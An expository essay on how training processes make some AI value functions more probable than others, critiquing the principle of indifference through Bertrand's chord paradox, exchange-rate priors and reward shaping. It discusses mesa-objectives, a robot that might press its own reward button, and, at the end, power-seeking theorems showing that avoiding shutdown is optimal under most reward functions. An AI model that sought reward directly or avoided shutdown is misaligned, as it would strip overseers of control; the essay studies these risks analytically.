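# How learning processes make some value functions more probable than others

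## What it means for some values to be more probable than others

People favour some outcomes over others, and some trained AI systems do too, at least in how they act. A person's preferences come from evolution, upbringing and accident. A neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called parameters, gets its preferences from training rather than from a programmer who writes them in. The same process could have produced an agent with different preferences, so we can ask how probable each result was. Philosophers, economists and machine-learning researchers have each studied parts of this question, mostly in separate vocabularies, and words like "goal" and "value" have several meanings.

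A value function ranks or scores outcomes to describe what an agent favours. A ranking puts outcomes in order, such as tea above coffee above water. A scoring assigns them numbers, which also show how much better tea is and can be used to choose between gambles. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan, 2024) reports a result by Bowling and colleagues that a reward function can capture a set of preferences only if those preferences obey five axioms. One of them, completeness, requires that every pair of experiences be comparable, such as a walk on the beach and breakfast. Someone who finds those two incomparable has values that no single score can express, so a value function can only approximate them, perhaps poorly.

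Reinforcement learning (RL) is training that makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher reward score. RL textbooks use "value function" differently, to mean an estimate of how much reward an agent can expect to collect from a given situation onward. An agent could estimate this perfectly without caring about reward, so the textbook sense doesn't apply here.

### Goals, behaviour and reward

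Apart from its textbook sense, "the agent's goal" can mean the reward signal that trained the agent, a goal represented inside it, or a summary of its behaviour. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) named these separately in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. The base objective is the criterion by which training selects among possible systems, which in RL is usually expected reward. If the trained system itself searches over possible actions, the mesa-objective is the criterion it uses to choose among them. The behavioural objective is the objective a perfect observer would infer from the system's behaviour.

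Hubinger and colleagues use a bottle cap to show that something can be selected for a purpose without having a goal. A designer searched for a shape that would keep water in a bottle, but the cap itself searches for nothing and has no goal. An observer can still credit it with the behavioural objective of behaving exactly like a bottle cap, but that description is true and useless. Evolution selected humans for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly the spread of an organism's genes through its own offspring and its relatives', yet few people care about the frequency of their alleles and many decide not to have children. Hubinger and colleagues offer evolution only as an analogy and admit that it would not survive close scrutiny, but it does establish that selection by a criterion need not produce agents who value that criterion.

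Economists have long had a version of the same dispute. Suppose a model attributes Franz's trip out for a cappuccino to his preference for coffee and his belief that there is none in the office. Economists disagree about whether that preference is a real state of Franz or shorthand for his movements. Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, argue that it is real. Archaeologists use pots and pans as evidence for theories about the society that used them, and Dietrich and List argue that choices can likewise be evidence for something other than choices. Okasha (2016), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Theory*, agrees when the aim is to describe agents, but thinks the behavioural reading is indispensable when the aim is to say how agents ought to choose.

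The dispute matters for prediction because behaviour alone doesn't settle which values produced it. A man who loses at chess may be trying to win but playing badly, or he may be losing on purpose. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) makes the general point that inferring preferences from choices requires an assumption about how rational the chooser is, and that failing to reach an achievable goal does not show a desire to fail.

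Behaviour is still the easiest thing to measure, and sometimes a score summarises it well. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained agents to reach particular coloured shapes in mazes. They then placed each agent in new mazes containing two objects and recorded which it reached first, over 100 episodes for each of 276 pairs. They fitted a single score to each object, and for about 90% of the pairs left out of the fitting, the scores correctly predicted which object was chosen more often. Nothing in the training required this consistency. These agents therefore have value functions in the descriptive sense, whether or not their networks contain anything that should be called a goal.

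That descriptive sense is the useful starting point. It covers agents with or without an explicit internal goal. It does not cover the reward signal, which is an input to learning. Whether the resulting agent favours reward is a separate question.

### A process and the spread of its results

A learning process is whatever turns a starting state, a body of experience and some chance into an agent with particular values. In symbols,

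$$v = L(s, e, c)$$

where *s* is the starting state, *e* the experience, *c* the chance events and *v* the value function that results. For a child, *s* might be a genome and *e* an upbringing. For a network, *s* is the initial setting of the parameters, *e* the training data and rewards, and *c* includes the order in which the data arrive. Brown and Young treat their own problem this way: they look for a map from the whole sequence of training stages to the preferences of the agent at the end.

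If all three inputs are fixed, the learning process produces one value function. If the chance events are redrawn many times, either alone or together with the starting state, the runs produce a distribution of value functions, and the probability of each is the share of runs that end with it. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues counted outcomes this way, though for small networks that sort inputs into two classes, not for agents with values. They trained between ten thousand and a million networks on the same examples, starting each from new random parameters and stopping it when it made no errors on those examples. They then counted how often each pattern of answers appeared on a separate set of test examples.

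Training a large language model ten thousand times would cost far too much, but a handful of runs is feasible. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes repeated runs of one training recipe that differed only in the seed, the number that fixes the random starting values and the order of the data. Benchmark scores varied between runs by roughly twice the error usually quoted, which reflects only the limited number of test questions. Scores are not values, but the experiment shows that "this recipe produces a model with property X" may describe only one of the models the recipe could have produced.

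The distribution also depends on what varies between runs. The probability that a child grows up to prize piety is very different across all births in a century than across births in a single monastery town. A claim that some value is probable is incomplete unless it specifies which starting states, experiences and accidents it covers.

These probabilities describe the learning process itself, whereas an observer's prior over values is the set of probabilities the observer gives to candidate value functions before considering particular evidence about the agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) distinguishes probability as evidential support, as a person's degree of confidence, and as a physical feature of a system. The spread of a learning process is the physical kind, and the observer's prior belongs with the other two. Suppose a bent coin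 lands heads nine times in ten. A stranger who has never seen it tossed may reasonably give heads a probability of one half without having learned anything about the coin.

David Lewis's Principal Principle, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* explains it, holds that someone who knows the chance of an outcome, and nothing else relevant, should be exactly that confident in it. So observers who learned the true distribution of a training process should set their own probabilities to match it instead of guessing. In practice observers rarely know the distribution, and they go wrong when they treat a prior chosen for lack of knowledge as a finding about the process.

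### Red balls

Suppose a robot earns a reward whenever it fetches a red ball, and it trains in a room where every ball is red and every red thing is a ball. It eventually fetches red balls reliably, but this behavior doesn't show whether it values red things, balls, or only things that are both.

At least four answers fit. The robot may favour having red things, having balls, having red balls in particular, or being rewarded. In the training room, all four goals would lead the robot to take the same action at every moment and receive the same rewards. They differ elsewhere, and the table shows what each would lead a competent robot to do in a new room if the reward rule stays the same, the robot knows the rule, and the button that delivers the reward is within the robot's reach.

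| What the robot favours | Blue ball | Red cube | Reward button, nothing fetched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red things | leaves it | fetches it | leaves it |
| Balls | fetches it | leaves it | leaves it |
| Red balls | leaves it | leaves it | leaves it |
| Being rewarded | leaves it | leaves it | presses it |

More practice in the original room cannot separate the four, because every further episode fits all of them equally well. Adding a blue ball or a red cube would separate some of them. Telling "red balls" from "being rewarded" is harder, since any record of rewarded behaviour also fits a desire for reward. That requires a case where pursuing red balls and pursuing reward lead to different behaviour. The four are also far from the only values that fit. Any mixture that gives some weight to colour and some to shape fits too, as does "small round things" if all the balls happen to be small.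 Hubinger and colleagues use a similar example, a maze in which every door is red, so that training cannot distinguish reaching doors from reaching red things.

An observer can still reason about the robot, and the standard tool is Bayes' rule. In its odds form it compares two hypotheses in the light of data *D*:

$$\frac{P(\text{balls}\mid D)}{P(\text{red things}\mid D)}=\frac{P(\text{balls})}{P(\text{red things})}\times\frac{P(D\mid\text{balls})}{P(D\mid\text{red things})}$$

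The left side is the posterior odds, the first fraction on the right is the prior odds, and the last measures how much better one hypothesis predicted the data. Both hypotheses predict the robot's behaviour in the training room equally well, so the last fraction is exactly 1, and an observer who began at 3 to 1 for balls stays there however many more episodes they watch in that room. Suppose the robot is then offered a blue ball and a red cube, and takes the ball. If a ball-lover would do so 90% of the time and a red-lover 10%, the fraction is 9 and the observer's odds become 27 to 1. A second observer who began at 1 to 3 for balls reaches only 3 to 1.

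The robot still ends up with particular values, so something besides the data must have determined them. This is its inductive bias, a learner's tendency to settle on some of the solutions that fit its data rather than others. Gordon and desJardins trace the idea to Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as any basis, other than consistency with the examples, for choosing one generalisation over another. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) gives an example. If we fit a curve $f(x)=\sum_j w_j x^j$ with many terms to points on a straight line, countless wiggly curves pass through every point. Adding a penalty $\sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$ with $\gamma>1$, which weights higher powers of *x* more heavily, makes the fit come out straight, although the wiggly curves remain available. Every learner has some such bias, and *Solomonoff induction* (2026) makes this point for every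 computable learning procedure.

An inductive bias is a property of the learner, while a prior describes what an observer believes. People confuse them partly because the mathematics can look the same. Mingard and colleagues estimated how often randomly chosen parameters would produce each function, kept only the functions that fit the training data, and compared the resulting probabilities with how often actual training found each function. The two matched closely, though the choice of optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, shifted the probabilities a little. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) likewise treats perfectly Bayesian training as an idealisation that real training departs from. When researchers speak of a network's "prior", they mean a physical fact about the network, which an observer may not know.

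### How a language model gets its training

Much of the recent evidence comes from language models, which are trained in stages. The first stage, pretraining, starts with random parameters and adjusts them to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. *Olmo 3* (2025), a model family with openly documented training, used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining and another 100 billion for midtraining, a shorter stage on more specialised data. The resulting base model has learned a great deal about people and what they care about, but, as *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) notes, nothing in this training ensures that it will follow a user's intentions.

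Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller, more selective set of data. In supervised fine-tuning, developers supply instructions paired with good responses, and the model becomes more likely to give those responses. The examples can teach values as well as manners, since a response that declines to help with a fraud also shows the model what to favour. Developers sometimes do this openly. Anthropic says that its training of Claude Sonnet 5.5 after pretraining aims for behaviour that fits the values in a written constitution.

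In reinforcement learning (RL), the model produces attempts, which a person, another model or an automatic check scores. An update then makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. *What Broke & Why* (2026) stresses that RL cannot reinforce an attempt the model never makes. In the terms used for the robot, each stage of training produces the starting state for the next. A robot trained from random parameters starts with no concept of reward, whereas a pretrained language model has already been trained on text about rewards, graders and tests when RL begins. The same reward could therefore produce different values in the robot and the language model.

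The red-ball room example leaves two questions open. The first is whether real learning processes, in people and machines, make some of the values that fit a learner's experience more probable than others, and by how much. The second is whether, when nobody knows the answer, an observer can express that ignorance by following the principle of indifference and giving every candidate value the same probability.

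## Why a uniform prior over values is not neutral

Under the principle of indifference, possibilities should get equal probability when there is no reason to favour one of them. Pierre-Simon Laplace's *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (English translation, 1902) defines the probability of an event as the number of cases that favour it divided by the number of all possible cases, provided we are equally undecided about each case. Suppose one of three urns, A, B and C, holds only black balls and the other two hold only white ones. Someone who doesn't know which is which should give a probability of 1/3 to drawing a black ball from urn C. Someone who knows only that urn A holds white balls should give 1/2. The urns are the same for both people, so on Laplace's account probability depends partly on what a person doesn't know.

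John Maynard Keynes gave the rule its present name, the principle of indifference, in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). He was mostly critical of the rule, but there is a good argument for it. An observer who has the same evidence about two candidate values, a liking for red and a liking for blue, has no reason to give a probability of 0.7 to red rather than to blue. Swapping the two words doesn't change the evidence, so it shouldn't change the probabilities, and if these are the only two candidates, each must get 0.5. The rule also has a good record in physics. Jaynes (1973), in *The Well-Posed Problem*, points out that James Clerk Maxwell correctly predicted the viscosity of gases by deciding which cases were equally possible, without any data on the positions and speeds of molecules.

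Keynes pointed out that if we have no reason to think red more or less probable than blue, we can conclude that they are equally probable only if any two probabilities can be compared. Some may not be comparable, just as some people can't rank a walk on the beach against breakfast.

A more practical difficulty is that the rule needs a list of alternatives, which we can't get from ignorance alone. Laplace discusses a mistake d'Alembert made about the chance of getting at least one head in two throws of a coin. D'Alembert counted three cases (heads on the first throw, tails then heads, and two tails) and got 2/3. Laplace counted four and got 3/4. We can tell that Laplace was right only because we know that heads on the first throw has probability 1/2 and each of d'Alembert's other two cases has probability 1/4. Without such knowledge, we would have no basis for correcting the list. Keynes's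 example is a man whose home we don't know. Under the rule, he is as likely to live in Great Britain as in France, and as likely to live in Ireland as in France, so he should be twice as likely to live in the British Isles as in France. But if we list the British Isles as one place, the rule makes them only as likely as France.

The same problem arises with the red-ball robot. A uniform prior over its four candidate values (red things, balls, red balls, being rewarded) gives being rewarded a probability of 1/4. But "being rewarded" could mean having the button pressed, seeing the score go up, or pleasing whoever set up the score. If we count these as separate candidates, there are six in all, and the total probability for reward rises to 1/2, even though we have learned nothing new about the robot.

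Keynes's remedy was to apply the principle of indifference only to alternatives that we can't split into further alternatives of the same kind. That works for countries, if no country contains another, but it is hard to see where the splitting would stop for values. A liking for red things divides into likings for scarlet things and for crimson things, and each of those divides again by size or shape.

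### Three answers about one chord

Continuous quantities make the problem worse. In 1889 the French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a puzzle about chords, the straight lines that join two points on a circle. He asked for the probability that a random chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle.

If the circle has radius 1, the triangle's side is √3. A chord whose midpoint is at distance *d* from the centre has length $2\sqrt{1-d^2}$, which is more than √3 exactly when *d* is less than 1/2. The puzzle is therefore to find how often a random chord passes within half a radius of the centre.

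Suppose we choose the chord's two ends at random on the circumference. Wherever one end falls, the chord's direction is uniform over the 180 degrees that lead into the circle. The chord is long if it lies within 30 degrees of the diameter through that end, on either side, so the probability of a long chord is 60/180, or 1/3.

Suppose instead that we pick a random point on a radius and draw the chord perpendicular to the radius at that point. Then *d* itself is uniform between 0 and 1, and the answer is 1/2.

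Or we could pick the chord's midpoint uniformly at random inside the circle. A chord is long when its midpoint falls in an inner circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area, so the probability of a long chord is 1/4.

Each of the three calculations gives equal probability to something, and nothing in Bertrand's question rules any of them out. Experiments don't settle which one is correct either. Jaynes and a colleague tossed broom straws onto a five-inch circle on the floor, and the lengths of 128 chords fitted the distribution that gives 1/2. Drory (2015), in *Failure and Uses of Jaynes' Principle of Transformation Groups*, stood a pointed stick upright at a random point on a circle and let it fall. It fell across the circle in 363 of 700 attempts, and 123 of those chords were long, a share of 0.339, close to 1/3. Both procedures select chords at random, but they produce different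 distributions, and the words "at random" don't specify which procedure to use.

Marinoff (1994), in *A Resolution of Bertrand's Paradox*, argues that Bertrand's question is vague and that clearly stated versions of it have different but consistent answers. This is a fair point about chords, but it doesn't rescue the principle of indifference. Shackel (2007), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*, quotes the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's objection that the principle was meant to supply probabilities where a problem leaves them out, so we no longer need it if somebody first has to tell us which quantity is uniform.

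Shackel also explains that this happens because chords form a continuum, so we can't find the probability of a set of chords by adding up the probabilities of its members. Indifference has to apply to sets of equal size instead, and comparing their sizes requires a measure, a rule for how big each set is. Chords have no natural measure, so we take one from the line or the plane, and we can do this in many ways.

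Weighting the methods equally does not settle the answer, because the average depends on which methods are included. The average of 1/3, 1/2 and 1/4 is 13/36, about 0.36. Adding Drory's falling-stick method, which gives 1/3, changes the average to 17/48, about 0.35. Since there are infinitely many methods, averaging over all of them requires a measure over methods, and Shackel argues that the whole paradox recurs in the choice of that measure.

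### An exchange rate between two goods

Values come in degrees, so the chord's problem applies to them too. Suppose an agent values an hour of walking (A) as much as *r* hours of television (B), and an observer knows only that *r* is between 1 and 4. How likely is it that *r* is below 2?

With a uniform prior on *r*, the answer is the length from 1 to 2 divided by the length from 1 to 4:

$$P(r<2)=\frac{2-1}{4-1}=\frac{1}{3}$$

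But the observer could equally well have asked how many units of A one unit of B is worth. That number is 1/*r*, and it lies between 1/4 and 1. The rate is below 2 exactly when 1/*r* is above 1/2, so a uniform prior on the inverse rate gives

$$P(r<2)=\frac{1-\tfrac12}{1-\tfrac14}=\frac{2}{3}$$

A prior that is uniform over a rate *r* is not uniform over its inverse, 1/*r*. The probability density of 1/*r* is sixteen times as high at 1/4 as it is at 1, so an observer who meant to assume nothing about the rate has made a strong assumption about its inverse. If a second observer with identical information spreads probability evenly over the inverse instead, one of them can think an event twice as likely as the other does.

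A prior could also be uniform over the logarithm of *r*, which makes *r* as likely to fall between 1 and 2 as between 2 and 4, since each range is a doubling. Or, if A and B have weights that add up to 1, the prior could be uniform over A's share, *r*/(1 + *r*), which runs from 0.5 to 0.8.

| Quantity with a uniform prior | Probability that *r* is below 2 |
|---|---|
| Rate, *r* | 1/3 |
| Logarithm of *r* | 1/2 |
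| A's share of the weight, *r*/(1 + *r*) | 5/9 |
| Inverse rate, 1/*r* | 2/3 |

Keynes borrowed a physical example of the same kind from Johannes von Kries. Suppose the volume of a fixed mass of some substance lies between 1 and 3. If equal intervals of volume are equally probable, the volume is as likely to be below 2 as above it. If equal intervals of density, the inverse of volume, are equally probable instead, the dividing point is a volume of 1½. Keynes argued that volume and density are two conventions for measuring one thing, and that equal steps in the numbers need not match equal steps in the thing itself. The same is true of numbers that measure how much more an agent cares about walking than about television.

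### Endless lists and duplicate formulas

The exchange rate has an upper and a lower limit, but value functions in general can form an endless list, such as wanting exactly one stamp, exactly two stamps, and so on. No uniform distribution over such a list exists, because the probabilities must add up to 1. If every entry has the same probability, the total is infinite when that probability is above zero and zero when it is zero.

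This argument relies on countable additivity, the axiom that the probability of an endless list of exclusive possibilities is the sum of their separate probabilities. Shackel notes that the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti saw no real justification for the axiom. Without it, an observer can give each value function probability zero and the whole list probability 1, but the results are strange. For example, two unrelated agents, A and B, might each draw a value function from a list numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. An observer who learns that A has number 5,000,000 must be certain that B's number is higher, because the numbers up to 5,000,000 together have probability zero. If the observer had looked at B's number first, they would have been certain that A's was higher.

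When there are infinitely many value functions, the proportion with a given trait also depends on the order in which we list them. Suppose infinitely many favour keeping promises and infinitely many don't. If we alternate between the two kinds, about half of any long stretch of the list favours promises. If we list two that favour promises for each one that doesn't, the share is about two thirds, even though both lists contain every value function exactly once. Any ordinary probability distribution over the list must make some value functions more probable than others, since only finitely many can have a probability above any given positive level. Simplicity priors, for example, give more probability to those with short descriptions.

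An actual network has finitely many parameters with finite precision, so a uniform distribution over its parameter settings does exist. But that distribution need not be uniform over values. If a million settings produce one set of values and ten settings produce another, the first set is 100,000 times as probable as the second.

Finite lists of formulas have a similar defect, because different formulas can express the same values. Doubling every score, or adding 5 to every score, changes none of an agent's choices, even between gambles. Suppose an observer lists every way to score tea and coffee with whole numbers from 0 to 10. Of the 121 ways, 55 put tea ahead, 55 put coffee ahead, and 11 are ties. Equal probability for each formula therefore gives a 1 in 11 chance that the agent doesn't care which it gets, while equal probability for each of the three preferences gives 1 in 3. If the observer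 only switches to a finer scale, from 0 to 100, the chance of a tie under equal probability for each formula falls to 1 in 101.

Reward functions in RL have many more duplicates. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that a designer can add a certain kind of term to any reward function without changing which behaviour is optimal. For a step from situation *x* to situation *x′*, the term is

$$F(x,x')=\gamma\,\Phi(x')-\Phi(x)$$

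where Φ gives each situation any number the designer likes, and γ, a number below 1, is the factor by which the agent discounts each further step into the future. Over a long run the terms cancel. The first step contributes −Φ(*x*₀) + γΦ(*x*₁), the second contributes −γΦ(*x*₁) + γ²Φ(*x*₂), and in the end only −Φ(*x*₀) is left, which depends on where the agent started and not on what it did. So a designer could pay the red-ball robot for every step towards a ball and charge it for every step away. The formula would look like a love of approaching balls, but the best behaviour would be the same as before. Since Φ can be anything, every set of preferences has infinitely many reward functions, and a count of reward functions isn't a count of values.

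An observer could remove the duplicates by keeping one formula for each set of preferences, for instance by fixing the worst outcome at 0 and the best at 1. With three outcomes, the only number left to choose is the score *m* of the middle one. But a uniform prior on *m* is not uniform on (1 − *m*)/*m*, the ratio of the gap above the middle outcome to the gap below it, so the exchange-rate problem remains. Counting rankings avoids numbers, but the result again depends on how the outcomes are listed. Tea comes top in half of the strict rankings of tea and coffee, but in only 2 of 6 if black coffee and white coffee count as separate outcomes.

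### Rules for choosing the right description

Jaynes thought that the principle was sound, but that people had applied it to events when they should have applied it to problems. Bertrand never specified the circle's size or position, so the answer, if there is one, can't depend on either. Jaynes turned these requirements into equations. For the answer to be the same for a circle and a smaller one inside it with the same centre, the chance that a chord passes within distance *d* of the centre must be $d^q$ for some positive number *q*. This already rules out choosing the chord's two ends at random, which gives a distribution of a different form. For the answer to stay the same when the circle is shifted slightly to one side, *q* must be 1. The answer is then 1/2, which agrees with the result from the straws.

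Drory replies that the same symmetries can lead to any of Bertrand's three answers, depending on how one imagines the chord being selected. A long straw can cross both a circle and a shifted copy of it, but a stick that falls from a point on the circumference can make a chord in both only if both circles pass through that point. For the stick, shifting the circle therefore amounts to turning it about that point, and the equations give 1/3. Jaynes had in effect assumed straws from the start. Gyenis and Rédei (2015), in *Defusing Bertrand's paradox*, show more generally that even when a group of symmetries singles out one uniform measure, relabelling the events need not preserve it.

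The method works fairly well for the exchange rate. Nothing in that problem fixes the units of A and B, or which good to name first. The uniform priors on *r*, on 1/*r* and on the logarithm satisfy the requirement that the units not matter, but the one on A's share doesn't. Only theogarithm and the share satisfy the requirement that the order of naming not matter. The logarithm is therefore the only one that satisfies both, and it gives 1/2. But whether to impose both requirements is a judgement about the goods. If A and B are both hours of the agent's time, the units aren't arbitrary. A rate of exactly 1 then means that the agent doesn't mind how it spends an hour, and an observer might reasonably treat rates near 1 as special. The logarithmic prior also has an infinite total without the limits of 1 and 4, so it isn't a probability distribution.

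Jaynes acknowledged limits, including an unsolved problem about a mixture of wine and water that is at least half wine. The probability that it is at least three-quarters wine is 1/2 under a uniform prior on the fraction of wine, but 1/3 under a uniform prior on the ratio of water to wine. Jaynes suspected that the problem leaves too much open for any answer to be indifferent to all of it. He also warned that having no reason to prefer one event to another does not make them happen equally often.

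Maximum entropy, which Jaynes also championed, is the rule of choosing the most spread-out distribution that fits what one knows, where $-\sum_i p_i \log p_i$ measures the spread. With *n* options and no other knowledge, it assigns 1/*n* to each, as indifference does, and so depends on the list of options in the same way. It goes beyond indifference when the observer knows more, such as the average rate among similar agents. For a continuous quantity, the entropy changes with the choice of variable, so maximising it over *r* gives 1/3 and maximising it over 1/*r* gives 2/3. The usual correction is to compute the entropy relative to a background measure, which somebody has to choose. Shackel and Rowbottom (2019), in *Bertrand's Paradox and the Maximum Entropy Principle*, find that the rule does no better than indifference on the chord problem and creates a further chord paradox.

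Harold Jeffreys, a British geophysicist and statistician, proposed a rule in 1946 that does give the same answer in every variable:

$$p(\theta)\propto\sqrt{I(\theta)}$$

Here θ is the unknown quantity and *I*(θ), the Fisher information, measures how sharply the probabilities of the data change as θ changes. Two observers can apply the rule, one to *r* and the other to 1/*r*, and they will agree as long as they agree on what data to expect. If they estimate *r* from the agent's choices with a typical error that is the same for every *r*, the Jeffreys prior is uniform on *r* and the probability of a rate below 2 is 1/3. If the typical error grows in proportion to *r*, the prior is uniform on the logarithm of *r* and the probability is 1/2. If they measure 1/*r* with an error of constant size, the probability is 2/3. The probabilities assigned to an agent's values therefore depend on how somebody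 plans to measure them, which is odd.

Reference priors, which the statistician José Bernardo introduced in 1979, share this difficulty. A reference prior is chosen so that, on average, the observer learns as much as possible from the data in the limit of many observations. With one unknown in a well-behaved model, this gives Jeffreys's prior, but with several unknowns the result can depend on which one the analyst ranks as most important.

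Jeffreys's rule fails when training is ambiguous. Let *w* be the weight the robot puts on colour relative to shape. In the original training room, *w* does not affect the robot's behaviour, so the Fisher information is zero for every *w* and the rule gives no prior. To get one, the observer would have to imagine a different experiment, one with blue balls, and the prior would depend on the experiment chosen.

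In *Paradox Lost*, the philosopher Michael Huemer would restrict indifference to explanatory variables. If *X* explains *Y*, the starting probabilities for *Y* have to come from those for *X*. Belrose and Pope (2024) quote this rule in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* but don't accept it. They also doubt that it would justify indifference over an AI's goals, because they think talk of goals is only a way of sorting patterns of behaviour.

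Huemer's rule counts against a uniform prior over values even on a more robust view of goals. A learner's starting state, experience and chance produce its values and are more basic than them. Suppose the strength of some taste is the sum of two independent influences, each uniform between 0 and 1. The sum can lie anywhere from 0 to 2, but it falls in the middle half of that range with probability 3/4, so a uniform prior on the causes does not give a uniform prior on the taste. Applying the rule to values therefore requires studying the learning process. The rule does not determine whether the prior on the exchange rate should be uniform over *r* or over 1/*r*, because neither explains the other.

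### Declining to name a number

Perhaps ignorance should not be represented by a single probability. Keynes reports that the logician George Boole thought complete ignorance of an event corresponds to the indefinite expression 0/0 rather than 1/2, and Keynes held that some probabilities have no numerical value. Modern theories of imprecise probability represent an observer's opinion by a set of priors. If the set contains the four priors in the table, the observer's probability that *r* is below 2 ranges from 1/3 to 2/3. This range looks much more like ignorance than any of the single numbers does.

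When the robot took the blue ball over the red cube, the odds that it valued balls rose by a factor of 9. If an observer's prior odds lie between two limits, both limits rise ninefold. But an observer who knew nothing would presumably have to allow every possible prior odds, however extreme, and multiplying them all by 9 gives the same set back, so that observer never learns. To learn, an observer has to exclude the extremes, and one who knows nothing has no grounds for excluding them.

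A more common objection is that people have to act, and acting requires a single probability. Adam Elga's *Subjective Probabilities Should Be Sharp* (2010) argues this with a pair of bets, adapted here to the exchange rate. One bet loses $10 if *r* is below 2 and wins $15 otherwise. The other wins $15 if *r* is below 2 and loses $10 otherwise. Someone who takes both gains $5 for certain. But if the probability that *r* is below 2 can be anything from 1/3 to 2/3, each bet could have an expected loss of up to about $1.67, so an observer offered them one at a time may turn down both. Defenders of imprecise probability reply that an observer who knows both bets are coming can plan for the pair, and the dispute continues.

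The complaint may well be right that anyone who acts sensibly has to act as if they had one definite prior, but that doesn't favour the uniform one. The classic betting arguments show that someone whose betting prices fit no single probability distribution can be offered a combination of bets that loses whatever happens. These arguments exclude incoherent prices, but the observers at 1/3 and 2/3 are both coherent. Offered even odds, one of them bets against a rate below 2 and the other bets on it.

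The observer also cannot always rely on data to correct a bad prior, because more episodes in the red-ball room would leave any prior unchanged.

### When equal probabilities are justified

An observer who calls a uniform prior over values neutral has already chosen the list or scale on which it is uniform. The observer who assigns a probability of 1/3 to an exchange rate below 2 would offer odds of two to one against it, which expresses a definite opinion about the agent rather than ignorance.

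A uniform prior can still be useful if the analyst states which quantity is uniform, over what range, and which outcomes count as distinct. Other people can then redo the calculation with a different choice, and some conclusions will stay the same. Keynes describes Henri Poincaré's result that, for a wheel with many narrow compartments in two alternating colours, almost any smooth distribution for where the ball stops gives each colour a probability near 1/2. Similarly, all four priors in the table give a probability close to 1/2 that the third decimal digit of *r* is even, but the probability that *r* is below 2 depends on which prior is used.

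Equal probabilities can also be based on knowledge. Norton explains in *Problems for Probability* that we give the faces of a die equal odds because we make dice as perfect cubes and roll them vigorously. Belrose and Pope add that equal odds for every angle at which a die might come to rest would be badly wrong, since dice almost never stop on a corner. Shackel later defended a version of the principle, but only for a restricted class of cases, in a 2024 book also called *Bertrand's Paradox and the Principle of Indifference*.

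Learning processes can have symmetries of this kind. Suppose an agent trains in mazes where the reward is on the left as often as on the right, and every training run is exactly as likely as its mirror image, in which the starting parameters, mazes and random events are all reversed. Then runs that end with a preference for left are as common as runs that end with a preference for right, and an observer who knows how the training works should give the two preferences equal probability. The symmetry doesn't determine what that probability is. Each preference might appear in 45% of runs, or each in 1% with no preference in the other 98%, and we would need more facts about how the agent learns to find out which.

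## What randomly drawn values would imply about behaviour

An observer who knows the objections to a uniform prior over an agent's values may still adopt one for lack of a better alternative. Under this prior, all values are equally likely, but the agent is still more likely to take some actions than others because some actions serve more of those values.

Suppose an agent must go Left or Right. Left leads to outcome A, and Right leads to a second choice, between B and C. We don't know how much the agent values the three outcomes, so we draw a score for each one independently from the same continuous distribution, such as the uniform distribution between 0 and 1. The agent then goes wherever it can get the highest score. Nothing distinguishes the three draws, so each outcome comes top with probability 1/3. Right is the better first move whenever B or C comes top:

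$$P(\text{Right is best})=P(\max(B,C)>A)=\frac{1}{3}+\frac{1}{3}=\frac{2}{3}$$

A bell curve would give the same answer.

We could instead represent our ignorance with a uniform distribution over the agent's deterministic policies. A deterministic policy fixes one action for every situation. There are four here, because each policy specifies Left or Right and also B or C, even if the agent never reaches the second choice. Two of the four begin with Right, so the probability of Right is 1/2.

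The 2/3 figure also depends on how we list the outcomes. Suppose A is a room with three chairs, and an agent that goes Left can choose where to sit. If we count each chair as a separate outcome, we draw five scores, and Right is best with probability 2/5. Whether we should count them separately depends on whether the agent cares which chair it sits in, but we assumed that we don't know the agent's values.

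### POWER

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) proved in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* that a similar imbalance exists in many other environments. Their setting is a Markov decision process, which has a finite number of states and actions, and fixed probabilities for which state follows each action. A reward function gives every state a number. The agent follows an optimal policy, which maximizes reward after discounting each further step by the factor γ. The reward function serves as the agent's value function here because the theorem assumes that the agent pursues it perfectly.

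The power of a state is, roughly, how well an optimal agent could do from there on average, across a distribution *D* of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}_D(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_{R\sim D}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\big]$$

$V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the highest total discounted reward that an agent with reward function *R* can expect from state *s* onward. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for already being in *s*, which the agent can't influence, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If scores are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the agent stays in whatever outcome it reaches, A has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one draw. The junction after Right has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. A state with three outcomes to choose from would have a POWER of 3/4.

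The theorem requires a symmetry in which the futures available after Right contain a copy of those available after Left. In the example, swapping A and B turns "end in A" into "end in B", which is available after Right. So if a reward function makes Left strictly better, swapping its rewards for A and B makes Right strictly better. Each function that favours Left is therefore paired with a different one that favours Right, and the functions that reward C most also favour Right. Turner and colleagues conclude that, if the two sets of futures also don't overlap, Right is optimal for most reward functions and leads to more POWER for most distributions.

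Exact copies are rare in complicated environments, so a second theorem covers agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. That average depends only on the states and cycles in which the agent settles. If one set of these contains a copy of another set plus additional states or cycles, optimal policies tend towards the larger set. Shutdown is usually a single state with no exit, so avoiding it is optimal under most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, the game ends if a ghost catches the player, while running away leaves thousands of possible cycles open. Running away is therefore optimal under most reward functions, though few of them resemble the game's own score.

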